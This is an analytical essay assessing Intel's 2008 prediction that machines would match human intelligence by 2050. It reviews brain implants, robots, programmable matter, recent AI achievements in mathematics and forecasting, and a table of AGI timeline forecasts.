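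Most other systems are at an earlier stage. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has more than 30 participants. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Its users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company is aiming for 140 through speech, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In Shanghai, a woman with ALS has two wireless implants, one of them for the tones of Mandarin. She produces about 80 characters a minute with more than 95% accuracy, or 110 with more than 90% when she speaks silently, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading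 brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026).

The best sustained speed, 56 words a minute, is faster than the 36 that people typically type on a smartphone but only about a third of the speed of conversation. An experimental system reached 78 words a minute in 2023, but *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that it got one word in four wrong. These devices are a great improvement for people who have lost the ability to speak, but anyone else can communicate faster by talking and doesn't need brain surgery to do it.

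Rattner had introduced the headset as a step beyond speech recognition, but the fastest implants are a form of speech recognition that uses electrodes instead of a microphone. By Shannon's measure, 56 words a minute is about five bits a second, far below billions of bits a second. The speech implants also only carry signals out of the brain, so users still read or listen to the replies.

The hope of merging people with machines has survived. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk shares it. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, calls his company's implant a "conduit between human intention and AI". The first user received the implant in June 2026, and Paradromics (2026) announced in September that she could speak through it in real time. Angle expects such implants to help people query and control AI models, which assumes that the models are already worth consulting.

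### Robots and shape-changing matter

The main example of what machines could do was Herb, a wheeled robot with one arm. Dave Ferguson and Siddhartha Srinivasa, of Intel's Pittsburgh laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, built it to clear up coffee mugs. Herb used a laser to find its way to a table and avoid obstacles. Cameras in its elbow then searched for black plastic mugs, which the software compared with a stored model. The software chose a mug, worked out a stable grip and planned the arm's path without a human operator. Srinivasa wanted Herb to work at human speed and not "sit around looking at the mugs for 20 minutes" first. This was a real achievement in an untidy setting, but Herb already had a model of the object it was looking for.

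Joshua Smith, of Intel's Seattle laboratory, showed a robot hand that followed an apple without a camera. Electrodes in the hand create a weak electric field, which is disturbed by nearby objects that conduct electricity, such as a moist apple. This lets the hand adjust its position before touching anything. Some fish navigate using a similar sense. Smith had earlier used the technique in Honda car seats to stop airbags from firing when they might injure the passenger. The technique works poorly on thin plastic or dry paper, and most robots still rely on cameras to find things. Some factory robots have related sensors in their outer skins, which let them stop before they hit anyone.

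Robots are only now approaching what Ferguson and Srinivasa wanted. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. That October 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, but planned to have human operators guide it remotely through difficult chores. In 2025, seventeen years after Herb, the robot vacuum cleaner was still the only common household robot.

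The final demonstration was the least realistic. Jason Campbell, another Intel researcher in Pittsburgh, was working on "programmable matter" made of tiny robots he called "catoms", which would roll over one another to change the shape of the whole. He imagined a phone made of two million catoms, each 200 microns (a fifth of a millimetre) across, that could turn into a larger device with a keyboard. He had brought flat prototypes that moved with electromagnets but could not change shape as a group, and an array of tiny glass hemispheres that might one day serve as shells.

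Campbell said that in four years on the project his estimate of the time needed had fallen from 50 years "down to a couple more years". Rattner replied, "that's the exponential". But a falling estimate shows only that a researcher has become more confident. Campbell also said he was less worried about fitting enough transistors into a catom than about "some other issues". A catom also has to move, grip its neighbours and receive power, none of which Moore's law improves.

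Intel closed the Pittsburgh laboratory in 2011, and nobody has built the phone. In 2014 Harvard researchers got 1,024 robots, each about three centimetres wide, to arrange themselves into flat shapes on a table over about 12 hours. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented programmable robots roughly the size Campbell wanted, each with an onboard computer. However, these robots swim in liquid and do not lock together into solid objects.

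### The prediction for 2012

Rattner's July remark to Computerworld, that the lines might start to blur by 2012, is vague enough to defend. In May 2012 researchers reported that a paralysed woman had used a brain implant to lift a bottle of coffee with a robotic arm and drink from it. But a paralysed man had moved a computer cursor with an earlier version of the implant in 2004, so by that standard the blurring began before Rattner's forecast. If he meant that the lines would blur for ordinary people, that had not started by 2012.

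The article's more specific examples are easier to judge, although it is unclear whether the date applies to them. Doctors were not using nanoscale machines to repair organs or unclog arteries in 2012, and they still do not in 2026. The nearest equivalent is a much larger device, a magnetically steered capsule that carries drugs through blood vessels. A team at ETH Zurich described it in 2025 after testing it in pigs and sheep. The prediction about blood sugar came closest to being right. Millions of people now wear continuous glucose monitors, but the sensor sits under the skin and does not float around the body, and the first such devices were on sale before 2008.

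### Whether AI needed any of this

Recent AI progress did not depend on brain interfaces, electric-field sensing or catoms. Language models learned from text, code and images that people had already produced, and users type or talk to them.

Robots are more relevant if human intelligence includes physical skill. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like one-year-olds. Rattner called robots "our favorite manifestation of machine intelligence", but AI became good at intellectual work well before it could reliably do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

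AI progress has since helped both brain interfaces and robots, the technologies that Rattner expected to bring people and machines together. Physical Intelligence built the software for its tidying robots on a model already trained on images and text from the web. Card and colleagues reached their highest accuracy after switching to a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation and that modern language models now use.

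## How the forecast stands in December 2026

Intel's date is still 24 years away, and neither Rattner nor Intel ever described a test for whether the forecast had come true. The three predictions that circulated in 2008 also need different tests. It is fairly easy to say whether people and machines have come closer together, but whether machines match or surpass human intelligence depends on which abilities count and which humans the machines are compared with.

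Rattner told the BBC that people and machines would get much better at communicating. A fair test is whether someone with no training can explain a task to a computer in ordinary language and get useful work back. In 2008 this worked only for a few narrow tasks. Language models, which Rattner did not mention in the keynote, have made it routine, so this prediction has come true decades early. The prediction remains open only if "closer" means joined through a brain interface, which healthy people still do not use.

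### Mathematics, forecasting and freelance work

The best evidence that machines have matched people comes from mathematics. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

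Benchmark problems have known answers, but AI has since solved problems that nobody had solved. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

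On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, one of Kurzweil's critics, wrote about the proofs in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, was also proved that month with the help of AI.

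AI now forecasts about as well as professionals do. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. The general public had fallen behind earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public dropped from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, in the year to October 2025.

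In tests on paid work, however, the best AI model still fails on most projects, though progress has been very fast. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, including video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026, the best score had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored about half that.

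A system can settle decades-old conjectures and still fail to produce an acceptable video, partly because people check the two kinds of work differently. A computer can verify a proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. The model can also keep trying, since one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough. A freelance client receives one video and judges it by eye, and a single bad scene can make it unacceptable.

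The freelance score also compares the AI with a specialist in each trade. No individual could pass most of these projects either, since few architects can also program a game and animate a film. A model that equals the professionals on 41% of them probably has a wider range than any one person. There is a good case that machines have already matched human intelligence if that means what a single person can do, but they have not matched everything that people can do between them.

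Most forecasters use the harder standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a reasonable test of Intel's headline if the headline is about intelligence, and no system passes it in December 2026.

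As for surpassing people, Intel wrote in its release only of machines overtaking humans "in their ability to reason". Machines have arguably done this in mathematics, which is about as pure a test of reasoning as there is. Vinge set a much higher standard in notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, where he expected technology to produce creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Nothing does this yet. But AI's abilities are so uneven that its best ones will be far beyond the human level by the time its worst ones reach it, so by Vinge's standard machines would match and surpass people at nearly the same time.

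### Is 2050 early or late?

Forecasters now define the events they predict more carefully than Intel did, but few define the same one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), among the most recent, said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave the earliest date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

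Larger groups have also made forecasts. About 1,800 people have answered the question on Metaculus about the first general AI system. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. According to AIMultiple, 205 experts and 52 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, replied.

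| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | A general AI system, with robotic skills | August 2032 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
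| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Intel's date is late compared with the individual forecasts from November 2026, and about typical of the two expert surveys. The panel's median of 2050 overstates the support for Intel's date, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts thought it somewhat more likely than not that 2050 would be too early, though combining two medians this way is only approximate. They were also very uncertain, putting a quarter of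 the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

The surveys deserve less weight, partly because both came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which were a large part of why Patel changed his mind. The same panel had also been too cautious about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems, a year after that forecast.

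Software shows a similar pattern. The evaluator METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. However, people who underestimate benchmark scores over 18 months are not necessarily wrong about the next 24 years.

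In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the answers gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Since a change of wording can move the date by 69 years, the closeness of 2047 to Intel's date is only weak support for the forecast.

The Metaculus forecast has its own weaknesses. Its question requires a system to withstand questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine and to assemble a car from instructions, among other things. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics could delay a pass until long after AI can do most office work. On the other hand, a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or make discoveries, and the forecasters are unusually interested in AI. The estimate has also moved sharply. According to The Decoder's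 *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it stood at mid-2057 in 2022, slightly later than Intel's date, and at October 2031 a year later.

The earliest forecasts in the table are fragile too. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Simple extrapolations then gave 2027 or 2028 as the date for an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the best human team. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. And less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up from AI by November at under 4%. The group was right to change its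 mind, but a model whose forecast was so far off in one quarter may be far off again in the next.

Erdil is the best-placed sceptic, since he had seen the autumn's results and still gave a median of 2040, ten years before Intel's date. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even if that plan succeeded, superintelligence would arrive ten years before 2050. On balance, 2050 is now a late but not outlandish date for machines to match human intelligence.

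### The other dates of 2008

In 2008, 2050 was a late date as well, at least among people who believed in the singularity. Vinge told the Singularity Summit that he was keeping his old forecast of 2030, barring major disasters. In his 2010 notes he repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Patel's present forecast also has a 2030 deadline.

Kurzweil expected AI to reach human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity, by which he meant people merging with machines, in 2045. Rattner used "singularity" in a narrower sense, much closer to what Kurzweil expected by 2029, so Rattner's date of 2050 was about twenty years more cautious than Kurzweil's equivalent forecast. Writers usually compare it with 2045 instead, as Grossman did, which makes the gap only five years.

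Peter Cochrane, the former head of research at the telecoms company BT, told Grossman that a significant machine intelligence would emerge around 2020 and that "by 2030 it really should be game over". His dates have held up better than his reasoning. He thought intelligence depended almost entirely on the number of networked sensors, but the language models that appeared around 2020 learned from text.

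Dharmendra Modha of IBM made the most testable forecast, and it failed. Wood reported that Modha expected his laboratory to simulate an entire human brain at full speed by 2018. His simulation on the scale of a rat's brain was then running at a tenth of real-time speed. In 2012 IBM simulated a network with about as many synapses as a human brain, but it ran roughly 1,500 times slower than real time. Nobody had run a simulation of that size at full speed by 2018, and AI advanced without one.

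John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the singularity "nonsense". He had reason to distrust optimists because, according to Grossman, he himself thought in 1956 that researchers could more or less finish the job in six months. He attached no date to his dismissal, so it cannot fail as Modha's forecast did, but the results of autumn 2026 make it much harder to defend.

Specialists' estimates were closer to Intel's date of 2050, which was a conventional one. According to AIMultiple, a survey of 21 experts at a 2009 conference on general AI pointed to about 2050, and plausibly sooner. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, reposted 2025) reports their survey from 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

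At 42 years, the forecast looked unusually far ahead for a public prediction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that people most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts agreed on a date no more than non-experts did, and that the two groups' predictions looked the same. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala accepted.

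Dating such predictions takes some judgement. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong explains that he used only dates people had actually predicted, or the midpoint if they gave a range. By that rule, Intel's headline gives a date of 2050, but Rattner's keynote gives none.

The dates that Patel and the AI Futures Project now expect are closer to 2028 than to Intel's 2050, although 2050 looks like the more careful forecast. A forecaster in 2008 would have said 2028 simply by following the habit of placing AI about twenty years away, which people have long mocked, as Grossman did in her report on the Summit.

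Grossman also hinted that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Rattner was 59 when he made his forecast, so he would be about 101 in 2050. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, or practically zero, in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used.

### Rattner's later statements

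Rattner seems to have published no firmer forecast since his heavily qualified remark to Network World in September 2009, and no later comment by him on the subject is well known. Most people who cited the forecast did so within about a year, usually to show that the singularity had respectable supporters. The Foresight Institute, for example, used the CNET report as evidence that Kurzweil's idea was gaining support, relying mainly on Rattner's position at Intel.
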